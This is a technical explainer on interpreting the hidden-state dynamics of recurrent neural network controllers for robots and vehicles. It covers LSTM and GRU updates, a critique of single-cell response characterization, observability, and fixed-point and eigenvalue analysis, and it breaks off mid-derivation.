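# Explaining the hidden-state dynamics of recurrent neural networks in safety-critical control

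## Recurrent networks and the hidden state

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one time step at a time and passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Its output therefore depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Engineers first used such networks mostly for speech, handwriting and text. They now also use them to control machines such as walking robots and drones. Many times a second, the network takes in sensor readings, updates its hidden state and sends a command to the motors.

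Training adjusts a recurrent network's weights until the controller performs well. The numbers in the hidden state result from this process rather than from human design, so they come without labels. Where a wrong command could injure someone, the people responsible for the machine have reason to ask what those numbers represent and how they change over time (their trajectory). Much of the work on this question uses dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a state evolves under a fixed rule.

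### Why a controller needs memory

Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van as a car approaches. For a second or so, the camera image shows the van but not the pedestrian. A controller that uses only the current image must give the same command as it would if the street had been empty all along, because the images are identical. To brake for the hidden pedestrian but drive on when the street is empty, a controller must retain information from earlier images.

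Robots face the same difficulty with quantities that no sensor measures. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) presents a neural controller for quadrotors (drones with four rotors). From the simulated drone's state, the controller receives the position, orientation, linear and angular velocity, and previous motor command, but not the actual motor speeds or the random outside force that stands in for wind. It also does not receive the drone's mass or the delay of its motors. The controller can detect a gust or a heavier battery only through a mismatch between recent commands and the motion that followed them, which requires memory because the mismatch unfolds over time.

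The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the controller's actions change the environment's state but the controller observes only part of that state. *ATRos* (2025), a controller for a robot with wheels on its legs, uses this model with terrain and outside forces as the unobserved part of the state.

Two common remedies are to give the controller a fixed window of past observations or a recurrent state, as *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) notes in its work on legged exploration. *ATRos* uses a fixed window. A safety assessor will like that no observation older than the window enters the calculation directly. A recurrent state has no such cut-off. The trained weights, rather than a figure in a design document, determine whether an input from ten seconds ago has faded completely or still affects the machine's behaviour.

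### The update, and what the gates do

All recurrent networks share one form:

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))$$

Here $h(t)$ is the hidden state at time step $t$, $x(t)$ is the input, and $F$ is the function that training produces. A controller also has a rule that turns the state, usually together with the current observation, into an action. $F$ normally stays fixed in operation, so a recurrent controller that adapts in flight to a new payload does so entirely through changes in $h$, with no change to its weights.

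In the plainest version of $F$, which Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, write out for several layers, each layer multiplies its old state by one matrix and its input by another, adds a constant vector and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Cut this down to a single unit, with an input weight of one, no constant, and the hyperbolic tangent as the nonlinear function, and what remains is

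$$h(t+1) = \tanh(w\,h(t) + x(t))$$

The hyperbolic tangent maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. The recurrent weight $w$ sets how strongly the last state feeds into the next. If $w = 0$, the unit has no memory, and its state is just the latest input mapped into that range. With any other $w$, the present state also depends on every past input, however faintly. One can analyse this network completely by hand, which is not feasible for a controller with hundreds of units.

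Most working controllers use something more elaborate, because the plain version is hard to train to hold information for long. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1995 and carries two vectors from step to step: a cell state $c$ and an output state $h$. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the usual form. Without its optional "peephole" connections from the cell to the gates, and with the time index shifted to match the update above, it reads:

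$$
\begin{aligned}
i &= \sigma(W_i x(t) + R_i h(t) + b_i) \\
f &= \sigma(W_f x(t) + R_f h(t) + b_f) \\
o &= \sigma(W_o x(t) + R_o h(t) + b_o) \\
z &= \tanh(W_z x(t) + R_z h(t) + b_z) \\
c(t+1) &= f \odot c(t) + i \odot z \\
h(t+1) &= o \odot \tanh(c(t+1))
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $R$ and the vectors $b$ are learned in training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so a gate scales each entry separately. The vector $z$ is the new content that could be added to the cell. The input gate $i$ sets how much of $z$ is added, the forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old content is kept, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell's content is passed to $h$.

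If a forget gate stays at 0.99 and no new input is added, about 37% of a cell-state entry remains after 100 steps, which is two seconds for a controller that runs at 50 steps a second. The first LSTMs had no forget gate (in effect $f$ was always 1), and researchers added it so that the network could clear its memory. Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with a single change, over 5,400 training runs, and found that the forget gate and the final $\tanh$ were the most critical parts. Their tasks were speech, handwriting and music, so the ranking may not carry over to control.

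The difference between the cell state $c$ and the output state $h$ matters for safety work. The entries of $h$ always lie between −1 and 1, but $c$ has no such fixed limit. It can grow step after step when $f$ and $i$ are both near 1, and *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) likens its entries to counters. When an output gate is near 0, the cell can hold a large value while the matching entry of $h$ is also near 0. A log of $h$ alone would then show little activity, even though the stored value could change a command as soon as the gate opens. Much of the literature calls $h$ alone the hidden state, but if the term means everything the network passes on to the next step, the hidden state of an LSTM is the pair $(c, h)$.

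The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, gets by with one vector and two gates. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it for translating English into French:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r &= \sigma(W_r x(t) + U_r h(t)) \\
u &= \sigma(W_u x(t) + U_u h(t)) \\
\tilde h &= \tanh(W x(t) + U(r \odot h(t))) \\
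h(t+1) &= u \odot h(t) + (1-u) \odot \tilde h
\end{aligned}
$$

The reset gate $r$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate $\tilde h$. The update gate $u$ then mixes the old state and the candidate, keeping the old value and ignoring the input when $u$ is near 1, and taking the candidate when $u$ is near 0. Because the two weights add up to one, a GRU cannot keep all of an old value and also add to it, whereas an LSTM cell can. A GRU state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, which makes it easier to prove limits on the state. Each unit has its own pair of gates, so Cho and colleagues expected some units to specialise in brief events and others in long-lasting ones. They also report that a $\tanh$ unit without gates gave no meaningful result.

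Both designs scale the old memory entry by entry and then add a new term. *Remember Where You Walk* traces this pattern through many other recurrent networks. Liquid networks, whose units respond faster or slower depending on their input, and state-space models, whose update is linear in the state, also fit $h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))$ when a computer runs them in discrete time steps.

### Where recurrent networks run in 2025 and 2026

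Transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks in language processing, but less so in vehicles and robots. A transformer keeps past inputs, or features computed from them, available and recalculates at each step how much weight to give each one.

Walking robots are the clearest case of recurrent networks in current use. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes learned walking controllers as small recurrent or feedforward networks with fewer than 10 million parameters. The controller has to produce a new command 50 to 200 times a second, which leaves little room for a big model. Some groups have tried transformers for walking, but these also have millions of parameters, not billions. In Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit, the network that keeps the robot upright while it walks and lifts is an LSTM with fewer than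 one million parameters, according to the company's *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (posted August 28, 2025, according to *The Latest From Agility*). The company calls the LSTM an "always on" safety layer, though the post gives no fall rates to support that description. Even so, the hidden state matters to the safety of at least one commercial humanoid.

Researchers have not settled which recurrent network works best for walking. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) compared a GRU, an LSTM and a state-space cell called S6 on two humanoid walking tasks with incomplete observations. With ordinary training, the GRU earned the lowest reward on both tasks and the S6 cell the highest. Adding a training term that shapes the hidden state narrowed the gap and gave the LSTM the highest reward on one of the two robots. Some designers avoid a general-purpose recurrent state, as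 *ATRos* does with its window. *Remember Where You Walk* gives its robot a learned memory indexed by place, which replaces a map. Walking controllers also use attention, the weighting mechanism inside transformers, in another way. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) uses it to encode the terrain around the robot.

Recurrent networks can be small enough to run on small on-board controllers. The *RAPTOR* network has 2,084 parameters and a hidden layer of 16 units, and it uses less than a tenth of the computing power available on even the most limited drones that Eschmann and colleagues flew. They tested it on ten real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining. PX4, an open-source flight-control program, now offers it as a module for version 1.18. PX4's *RAPTOR* documentation labels the module experimental, to be used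 at one's own risk, and recommends first testing it with a spring-loaded switch that hands control back when the pilot lets go. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) uses the same network in a navigation system that follows instructions in words, with a large model planning the path and the recurrent network driving the motors.

The evidence is weaker for state estimation, which means inferring quantities such as speed or load from indirect measurements. Zhang and Xu list it among the common uses of recurrent networks, but as an introductory remark rather than a finding. *ATRos* estimates its robot's body velocity from a window of observations, so the task does not require recurrence.

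The use of recurrent networks seems to have declined most in motion prediction, which forecasts where other road users will go. Older predictors ran each vehicle's track through an LSTM. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) still cites one of these, alongside several predictors built on attention. *LTMSformer* (2025) is a transformer, and *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys a further move towards large pretrained models. These are all research papers, and it is harder to establish what production cars run. One product with public code is openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, a third-party write-up and so a weak source, its earlier driving model used a GRU to connect successive camera frames. The release notes for *openpilot 0.10.3* describe an attention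 layer in that role, which uses only present and past frames.

Recurrent networks are still used mainly in the fast inner control layer of robots, just above the motors, while transformers now handle much of the slower work with images and traffic.

### Explaining a decision and explaining the dynamics

Writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely, often interchangeably. It is useful to define interpretability as how far a person can follow the network's own computation, and explainability as how well somebody can produce an understandable account of its output, by any method. A fluent explanation of a huge network can have little to do with what the network computes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the actual computation, and an unfaithful explanation may well be worse than none in a safety argument.

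A saliency map shows which inputs most affected an output. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* that such methods mostly explain single actions over short horizons and seldom a strategy that unfolds over time. When the car brakes while the pedestrian is behind the van, a saliency map of the current image can highlight the van, the kerb or the road, but it cannot highlight the pedestrian, who is not in the image. The reason for braking is in the hidden state. Tracing it back to the earlier frame that put it there would explain this decision.

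Nobody could learn from it what would happen if the van were twice as long or a cyclist crossed in between. Predicting that requires knowing how $F$ changes the state from many starting points and under many inputs. It also requires knowing about the surroundings, because a controller normally works in closed loop, meaning that its actions change what its sensors pick up next. Li and colleagues therefore treat the state of the environment and the hidden state as one joint state, and they criticise earlier dynamical studies of recurrent networks for rarely doing so.

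### Four questions for a safety assessor

Ideally, the *RAPTOR* drone's hidden state would store information about its thrust-to-weight ratio, and the car's would store information about the pedestrian. Eschmann and colleagues could read the drone's ratio out of its hidden state, though they never trained the network to report it. It is just as important to learn what else the state stores and whether any of it affects the commands.

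The hidden state has to react quickly and forget at the right time. The car must remember what it saw until it has passed the van, but if the memory never fades, it will keep braking for someone who has left. The drone team tested their controller by switching it on in mid-air at 4.5 metres per second with its hidden state reset. It had to pick up the drone's characteristics before the drone crashed, and it recovered. They had trained it on five-second sequences, yet it flew for 50 seconds and, in other flights, until the battery was empty, and the team noticed no limit. This is good evidence for flights of several minutes but much weaker evidence for a machine that runs for a whole shift.

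Under a steady input, the hidden state may settle at one value, settle at one of several values depending on what came before, or go round in a cycle. Some cycles are wanted, as in walking, while others are faults. Eschmann and colleagues saw some of their drones bob slowly up and down, and reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The delay was outside the network, so a study of the network alone could easily have missed it.

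Whether the hidden state can reach a value that produces an unsafe action depends on every history the machine could meet, not just the typical ones. Test drives can find a bad state but cannot show that there is none. Zhang and Xu compute the set of all states that a closed-loop system can be in after a given number of steps. If that set stays clear of the unsafe region, the system is safe for that long, at least in the model. Frey and colleagues consider certification an open problem for legged robots, partly because it is hard even to define a safe state when the sensors leave out so much. For the car, the assessor would want to know whether any sequence of images, however odd, could produce a hidden state that makes the car fail to brake for a person standing in plain view.

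## Testing single cells with step and sine inputs

Control engineers often test an unfamiliar device, such as an amplifier or a shock absorber, by feeding it a simple signal and recording the output. A step, or sudden jump in the input, shows how far the output moves and how long it takes to get there. A sine wave shows how well the output follows an input that keeps changing. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018), Hasani, Amini and colleagues applied this procedure to trained LSTMs, one cell at a time, and called it response characterization.

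A cell here is one entry of the cell state $c$, together with the matching entry of $h$ and the gates that act on it. The method assigns each cell a speed, which is related to how fast the hidden state reacts and forgets. Hasani and colleagues also use it to predict which cells matter most to the network's output.

### The procedure and its five measures

Hasani and colleagues first isolate a cell by taking its own input and recurrent weights from the trained network and building a one-cell system from them. In a 128-cell layer, each gate has 128 × 128 = 16,384 recurrent weights. A one-cell system can use only the weight from the cell's output back to itself, so testing every cell in turn uses only 128 of each gate's recurrent weights.

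The isolated cell then receives two test signals over $T$ time steps. The step input is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, and the sine input is $x(t) = \sin(2\pi f t)$. Hasani and colleagues adapt both signals to the training data, taking account of the number of input channels, the range of the inputs and their main frequencies. They then compute five measures from the cell's output $y(t)$:

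- The output change, or delta response, is the final steady output after the step minus the output before it. Hasani and colleagues call a cell excitatory if the change is positive and inhibitory if it is negative.
- The settling time runs from the jump in the input until the output is "within a 90% threshold window" of its final value. The natural reading is that the output has completed 90% of its move.
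- The amplitude is the size of the output's swing under the sine input.
- The frequency is the one at which the output has the most power, $\hat f = \arg\max_f S_{yy}(f)$, where $S_{yy}$ is the output's power spectrum.
- The correlation is $\sum_t (x(t)-\bar x)(y(t)-\bar y)$, where the bars denote averages over time.

Finally, Hasani and colleagues rank the cells on each measure and remove cells from the full network to see whether the highly ranked ones matter more.

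### A unit that can be worked out by hand

A leaky unit is simple enough to show what these numbers mean:

$$h(t) = a\,h(t-1) + (1-a)\,x(t)$$

At each step the unit keeps a fraction $a$ of its old state and takes the rest from the input. A GRU unit does the same if its update gate stays at $a$ and its candidate value equals the input. Suppose the state is 0 when the input jumps to 1. After $n$ steps the state is $1-a^n$, so it reaches 90% of its final value once $a^n \le 0.1$, which means

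$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln a}$$

For $a = 0.9$ the right-hand side is 21.9, so the unit needs 22 steps. For $a = 0.5$ it is 3.3, so the unit needs 4. At 50 updates a second, these steps take 0.44 and 0.08 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres and 1 metre.

The output change is 1 for both units, so it cannot tell them apart. The amplitude can, but it depends on the test frequency. A leaky unit scales a sine wave by

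$$\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-2a\cos\omega+a^2}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi f}{50}$$

At one cycle per second, the slow unit's output amplitude is 64% of the input's, and the fast unit's is 98%. At five cycles per second, these figures fall to 17% and 75%. A ranking of cells by amplitude therefore applies only to the frequency tested.

A cell's output can have the same frequency as its input and still lag behind it. A leaky unit, for example, is linear, so its output always has the same frequency as its input, but at one cycle a second the slow unit lags by about 46 degrees, or 0.13 seconds. Hasani and colleagues nevertheless infer from the frequency measure that almost 90% of the cells in one network kept nearly the same phase as their input. The correlation responds to a lag, but it also falls when the output shrinks. Because it is a plain sum, it can exceed 1, unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient.

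### Results on four datasets

Hasani and colleagues first trained a 64-cell network to recognise handwritten digits, giving it each 28 × 28 image as a sequence of 784 pixels. The settling times separated about 20 fast cells from 10 slow ones. As a check, they sorted the cells by settling time and plotted all their outputs while the full network processed an image of a 6. The fast cells responded almost at once and the slow ones somewhat later. This is the paper's only direct check of settling time, and it is a visual inspection of one example.

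They then trained 128-cell networks on four tasks: the digits, forecasting the S&P 500 stock index, forecasting carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and classifying the local structure of proteins. The table lists each measure's average over the cells, followed by a figure for the spread that the paper labels variance.

| Network | Settling time | Output change | Amplitude | Correlation | Frequency |
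|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6.96 ± 4.08 | −0.04 ± 0.58 | 0.73 ± 0.30 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 9.83 ± 0.46 |
| Stock index | 5.62 ± 1.73 | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.31 ± 0.05 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 2.86 ± 2.19 |
| Carbon dioxide | 5.65 ± 1.64 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 9.83 ± 0.08 |
| Protein | 7.96 ± 6.65 | 0.08 ± 0.54 | 0.68 ± 0.22 | 2.07 ± 1.21 | 10.36 ± 1.65 |

The average output change is close to zero everywhere because the effects of excitatory and inhibitory cells cancel out, so the spread is more informative. Differences between rows may partly reflect the test signals, which were fitted to each dataset.

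Hasani and colleagues write that the protein network's cells had the fastest dynamics, with the smallest settling times, but in their table this network has the longest average settling time of the four. Its spread is also the largest, so it may contain some very fast cells and a few very slow ones. The paper does not offer that explanation, and as written, the text and the table conflict. Confusing the fastest network with the slowest would be a serious error in a controller's safety document.

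### Does removing a cell confirm its rank?

To test the rankings, Hasani and colleagues removed individual cells from the 128-cell networks and measured the effect on error. They used the misclassification rate for the digit and protein tasks, and the mean absolute error for the two forecasting tasks.

In the carbon dioxide network, removing cells with a high amplitude or a large output change in either direction tended to do more damage. They report the same pattern for the digits, with a dramatic loss of accuracy. In the stock network, most cells scored low on both measures, but those at the extremes mattered more, roughly the last nine when ranked by amplitude and the first 40 and last 29 by output change. In the protein network, the average error stayed about the same whichever cells they removed. They count this as a success too, because they had predicted from the two measures that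 all its cells contribute equally.

The protein result is hard to accept as confirmation of the method. In the table, output change and amplitude vary almost as much across the protein network's cells as across the digit network's, where these measures are supposed to identify the important cells. For the digit network, the paper first takes the amplitudes to mean that the cells contribute about equally, then later reports that the high-amplitude cells matter most. If similar spreads can be used to predict either equal or unequal importance, the ablations cannot really refute the method.

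The plots also smooth the results with a moving average over 23 cells, so they can show that one part of the ranking matters more than another, but not that the method identifies a particular important cell, which is what an auditor would want. The paper does not report a rank correlation between predicted and measured importance, or compare the method with a simpler guide, such as the size of each cell's weight in the output layer. That weight ought to matter, because a cell whose value varies widely still has almost no direct effect on the output if its weight is near zero.

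### Larger networks

Hasani and colleagues also retrained the networks at sizes from 32 to 320 cells. The average amplitude fell roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of cells. They attribute this to each cell needing to contribute less when the network has more cells. The relation cannot be exact, because the digit network's amplitude of 0.73 at 128 cells would imply 2.92 at 32 cells, and an LSTM output stays between −1 and 1, so it can vary by at most 2.

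Settling times changed little with network size, which suggests that the networks learn their speeds from the data. The exception was again the protein network, whose settling time fell quickly as cells were added. Hasani and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the network was memorising its training examples. If they are right, a shift in settling times might be a warning sign of overfitting, but one network is weak evidence for this.

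The paper claims that the method scales to LSTMs with millions of parameters, but a single layer of 320 cells with one input has only about 412,000. That is still not far from the size of real controllers, such as the LSTM in the Digit humanoid, which has fewer than a million. The computation needed to test cells one by one grows in proportion to their number, so computing power is not the obstacle to scaling.

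### What isolation leaves out

A cell's speed inside the network can differ greatly from its speed in isolation. Consider two leaky units that feed each other. Each new state is 0.5 times the unit's own old state, plus 0.45 times the other unit's old state, plus 0.05 times the input. In isolation, each unit settles in 4 steps and reaches 0.1 when the input jumps from 0 to 1. Together, the two states stay equal, so each follows

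$$h(t) = 0.95\,h(t-1) + 0.05\,x(t)$$

Each unit now takes 45 steps to settle at 1. Testing the units in isolation understates both the settling time and the output change about tenfold. If the weight of the connection between the units is −0.45 instead, the pair settles in a single step. The slow memory in the first case is a property of the pair, so studying either unit alone cannot reveal it.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) cites earlier findings that units with interpretable behaviour are no more important to a network's performance than other units, so it aims to interpret the whole hidden state.

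A unit's speed can also be measured without isolating it from its network. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, gave an LSTM language model the same passage after different opening words. During the shared passage, any remaining difference in a unit's activation had to come from the earlier words. They defined the unit's timescale as the time this difference took to fall by half, based on a fitted curve. Of the 635 units they could measure in the model's upper layer, about 70% had timescales under 3 words and about 13% had timescales over 7. Some units' activations still differed strongly after more than 20 shared words. The timescales were fairly similar on a second body of text, with a correlation of 0.82.

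The same design would work for the car that passes a parked van. An engineer could leave every connection in place and replay the drive with and without the pedestrian, using identical images once the pedestrian is out of sight. The time until the two hidden states agree again would measure how long the network retains information about the pedestrian.

### Why two signals cover so little

For a linear system that starts at rest, the response to one step determines the response to every other input, because any input is a sum of shifted and scaled steps. A gated cell is nonlinear, and its settling time depends on the input. Suppose an LSTM cell's gates depend only on the current input and its forget gate is $f = \sigma(3 - 2x)$. When the input rises from 0 to 1, $f$ drops to 0.73 and the cell state covers 90% of the distance to its new steady value in 8 steps. A rise from 0 to 2 takes 2 steps,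 while a fall back to 0 takes 48 because $f$ returns to 0.95.

Hasani and colleagues use only a rising step, so their test would miss this cell's slow return after the input falls. Their test measures how fast a cell reacts to a new input, which for a gated cell is a poor guide to how fast it forgets. In the car, the cell's response to the falling step determines how long braking continues after the pedestrian has gone.

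Chien and colleagues saw timescales change with the input in a real network. When the earlier text ended in a full stop, most units showed little trace of it afterwards. Their language model had apparently learned to clear much of its memory at the end of a sentence, so a timescale measured across a comma would not apply across a full stop. A driving network could also have learned to clear its memory on certain inputs, perhaps ones unrelated to whether the pedestrian is safe.

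*Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory* (2020) gives a more general account of how recurrent networks with random noise respond to inputs. It expresses the response as a series of terms of increasing order. In such a series, the first term describes the network's linear response, and the higher terms describe how inputs at different times combine. One step and one sine wave test only a few of those combinations. Hasani and colleagues accept that simple test signals cannot fully capture an LSTM's dynamics, and claim only that they reveal useful parts of them.

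### From datasets to machines

The paper opens with robot control and autonomous driving, which its authors say require explainability metrics before deployment, but none of its experiments involves either. In all four tasks, the network classifies or forecasts recorded data, so its output never affects its later input. In a closed loop, the vehicle or robot also adds delays that an isolated cell's settling time does not include.

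At about the same time, the group trained a small network modelled on part of a worm's nervous system to park a rover (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018, *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*). They cite response characterization as earlier work but analyse this network differently. They record its neurons during the parking manoeuvre and classify each one by whether its activity moves with that of a motor neuron, moves against it or switches between the two. This keeps the connections and the closed loop in place, but a neuron that moves with the motor command is not necessarily causing it.

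No other group appears to have published a replication of response characterization, and no one appears to have used it on a working controller. The code is public, but Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it as created and last updated on September 6, 2018, in an entry compiled more than six years later. The method takes little compute and could be a quick first check for unusually slow cells, but the evidence so far does not support using it for certification.

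### Can the outputs reveal the hidden state?

Hasani and colleagues connect their method to observability, a property from control theory. A system is observable if, for any two different starting states, some sequence of inputs makes the outputs differ. This matters for safety because an unobservable system can have two different internal states that produce the same outputs whatever inputs an engineer applies.

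Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved when plain recurrent networks have this property. In the notation of the 2018 paper, the networks have the form

$$h(t+1) = \sigma(R\,h(t) + W\,x(t)), \qquad y(t) = C\,h(t)$$

The theorem requires a suitable nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as the S-shaped curve used in gates. It also requires that every row of $W$ be nonzero and that no two rows be equal or exact opposites, so that the input drives every unit differently. Such a network is observable if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

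- No nonzero difference between two states disappears under both $R$ and $C$. In symbols, $\ker R \cap \ker C = \{0\}$.
- No group of units is cut off from the output. A group is cut off if its units have no weight in $C$ and send signals only to one another.

These conditions are not equivalent, although the supplement to the 2018 paper says they are. Suppose $R$ is the identity matrix and the output is the first of two units. No difference between states disappears under $R$, but the second unit is cut off. Now suppose $R$ is zero and the output is the sum of the two units. Neither unit is cut off, but the states (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) give the same output, and the next update erases the difference between them. Neither network is observable. The supplement's final rule is correct for plain networks of this class: if $R$ is invertible and every column of $C$ is nonzero, the network is observable.

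The 2018 paper also links observability to a unique set of internal parameters, but Albertini and Sontag treat observability and recovering the weights as separate problems. Observability is whether states can be told apart when the weights are known, while recovering the weights assumes a known starting state.

The theorem does not cover LSTMs, because their gates multiply signals together. Albertini and Dai Pra (1996), in *Recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems*, extended the conditions to networks with a linear part, but not to gates. The supplement instead examines the parts of an LSTM separately. For the gates it relies on *Observability of Neural Network Behavior*, in which Garzon and Botelho use "observable" in a different sense, to mean that a simulation with small errors at every step stays close to some true path of the system. The result the supplement seems to use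 applies to maps with finitely many possible outputs, whereas a gate can take any value between 0 and 1. Garzon and Botelho also note that combining maps that are observable in their sense usually destroys the property, so an argument from the parts to the whole would need a further proof.

Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that the observable regions of an LSTM are hard to define and still need rigorous study. They offer response characterization as an empirical way to find these regions, but the step and sine tests do not test for observability. Testing observability requires comparing different starting states under the same inputs, and these tests change the input without ever comparing starting states.

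Engineers can sometimes estimate an LSTM's state without settling this question. *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems* (2019) models a physical process with an LSTM and adds an observer, a second system that estimates the LSTM's state from measured inputs and outputs. The estimate converges to the true state if the LSTM's weights meet a stability condition. Under that condition, even an observer that ignores the outputs would converge, because the effect of the starting state fades, but using the outputs speeds up convergence. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) extends the approach to processes with disturbances, where the estimate is guaranteed to converge fully only if one class of disturbance dies away.

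For a whole network, the equivalent of settling time is how long the fading takes. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) defines an LSTM's recovery time by comparing two runs, one with normal inputs and one with a temporary anomaly. Recovery time is the interval from when the inputs become identical again to when the outputs come within a chosen tolerance of each other and stay there. Unlike the single-cell test, this test keeps all the connections and measures forgetting directly. The paper also proves an upper limit on recovery time for LSTMs that meet a stability condition of the same kind. Such a condition rules out some useful memories. For example, a network that must remember indefinitely whether a pedestrian appeared has to stay in a different state depending on whether one did, even when all later inputs are the same, and the condition prevents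 this.

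## Fixed points and the memories they hold

Give a recurrent network a steady input and its hidden state will often come to rest. The value where it rests is a fixed point, a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged:

$$h^* = F(h^*, x)$$

If every trajectory leads to the same fixed point, the hidden state eventually loses all information about what happened before the input became steady. If there are two stable fixed points, it can indefinitely keep a record of which of two things happened. An engineer who finds the fixed points therefore learns where the state settles and something about how long it retains information.

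### Searching for the points

A network with hundreds of units gives too many equations to solve by hand. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, replaced the equations with a minimisation. They hold the input constant and measure how far the state would move in one step:

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h,x) - h \rVert^2$$

The quantity $q$ is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. To find the zeros, the analyst runs the trained network on ordinary inputs, records the hidden states it visits and uses each one as a starting guess. The analyst then adjusts each guess in small steps to reduce $q$, much as in training, except that the state changes and the weights stay fixed. Starting from visited states keeps the search in the region where the network operates.

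Some searches end where $q$ is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak also keep these slow points, because a trajectory that passes close to one can linger there. *Opening the black box* (*Neural Computation*, 2013) applies the method to three trained networks: a three-bit memory, a sine-wave generator and a network that averages two successive inputs. In each case, the fixed and slow points were enough to infer how the network performed its task.

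In the three-bit memory task, each of three input channels occasionally delivers a pulse of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs must hold the last pulse on its channel, so there are eight combinations to remember. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) trained a GRU on this task and found stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, with saddle points between them. A pulse pushes the state from one corner past a saddle to the next, where it stays until another pulse arrives.

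### Eigenvalues and memory times

Once the analyst has a fixed point, the next step is to find out what happens around it. A small displacement $\Delta h$ from the fixed point changes at each step approximately as follows:

$$\Delta h(t+1) \approx J\,\Delta h(t), \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}$$

The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives at the fixed point. It multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the displacement shrinks if $|\lambda|$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. All the eigenvalues of a stable point have magnitudes below 1, while a saddle has some above 1 and some below. A complex pair of eigenvalues makes the state spiral.

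After $n$ steps a displacement has shrunk to $|\lambda|^n$ of its original size, so it falls to about 37% after

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

steps. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives 9.5 steps and one of 0.99 gives 99.5. The formula is very sensitive near 1. An eigenvalue of 0.995 gives 199.5 steps, so an error of 0.005 can double the estimated memory.

The Jacobian shows what single-cell tests missed in the two leaky units that seemed fast in isolation but were slow as a pair. Its eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the first gives a memory of 19.5 steps for the sum of the two states. If the connection between the units is −0.45 instead of 0.45, the eigenvalues are the same, but the slow one now belongs to the difference between the states. The input reaches both units equally and adds nothing to that difference, so this pair settled in a single step. An eigenvalue gives only the lifetime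 of a memory. To find which inputs enter it, the analyst needs the matching left eigenvector, whose weights measure how much of an input goes into the memory. The right eigenvector is the direction in which the state holds it.

Eigenvalues also describe only the long run. Take a network of two units with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a displacement of 1 in the second unit drives the first unit up to almost 3.9 after nine or ten steps before the effect fades. If the first unit steers a vehicle, that swing may well matter more than the eventual decay.

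The mathematical support for this analysis is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that the true dynamics close to a fixed point are qualitatively the same as the linear approximation, provided that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. Long memories need eigenvalues close to 1, so the memories of most interest are the closest to violating this condition. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but say it does not seem to have caused major problems in practice.

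### A latch made from one unit

For the one-unit network $h(t+1) = \tanh(w\,h(t) + x(t))$, the Jacobian is a single number, which at a fixed point equals $w(1-h^2)$.

With $w = 0.5$ and no input, the only fixed point is 0. The eigenvalue there is 0.5, so a disturbance fades with a memory time of 1.4 steps.

With $w = 1.5$ and no input, the unit has three fixed points. The one at 0 is unstable, with an eigenvalue of 1.5. The other two, at about +0.859 and −0.859, are stable, each with an eigenvalue of 0.39. Any positive state, however small, converges to the upper point and any negative state to the lower one, so the unit is a latch that stores one bit.

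Now apply a constant positive input to a unit that rests at the lower point. As the input rises, the lower stable point and the unstable one move towards each other. They meet where the slope $w(1-h^2)$ equals 1, at $h = -0.577$. The input at which this happens is

$$x = \operatorname{artanh}(h) - w\,h = -0.658 + 0.866 \approx 0.21$$

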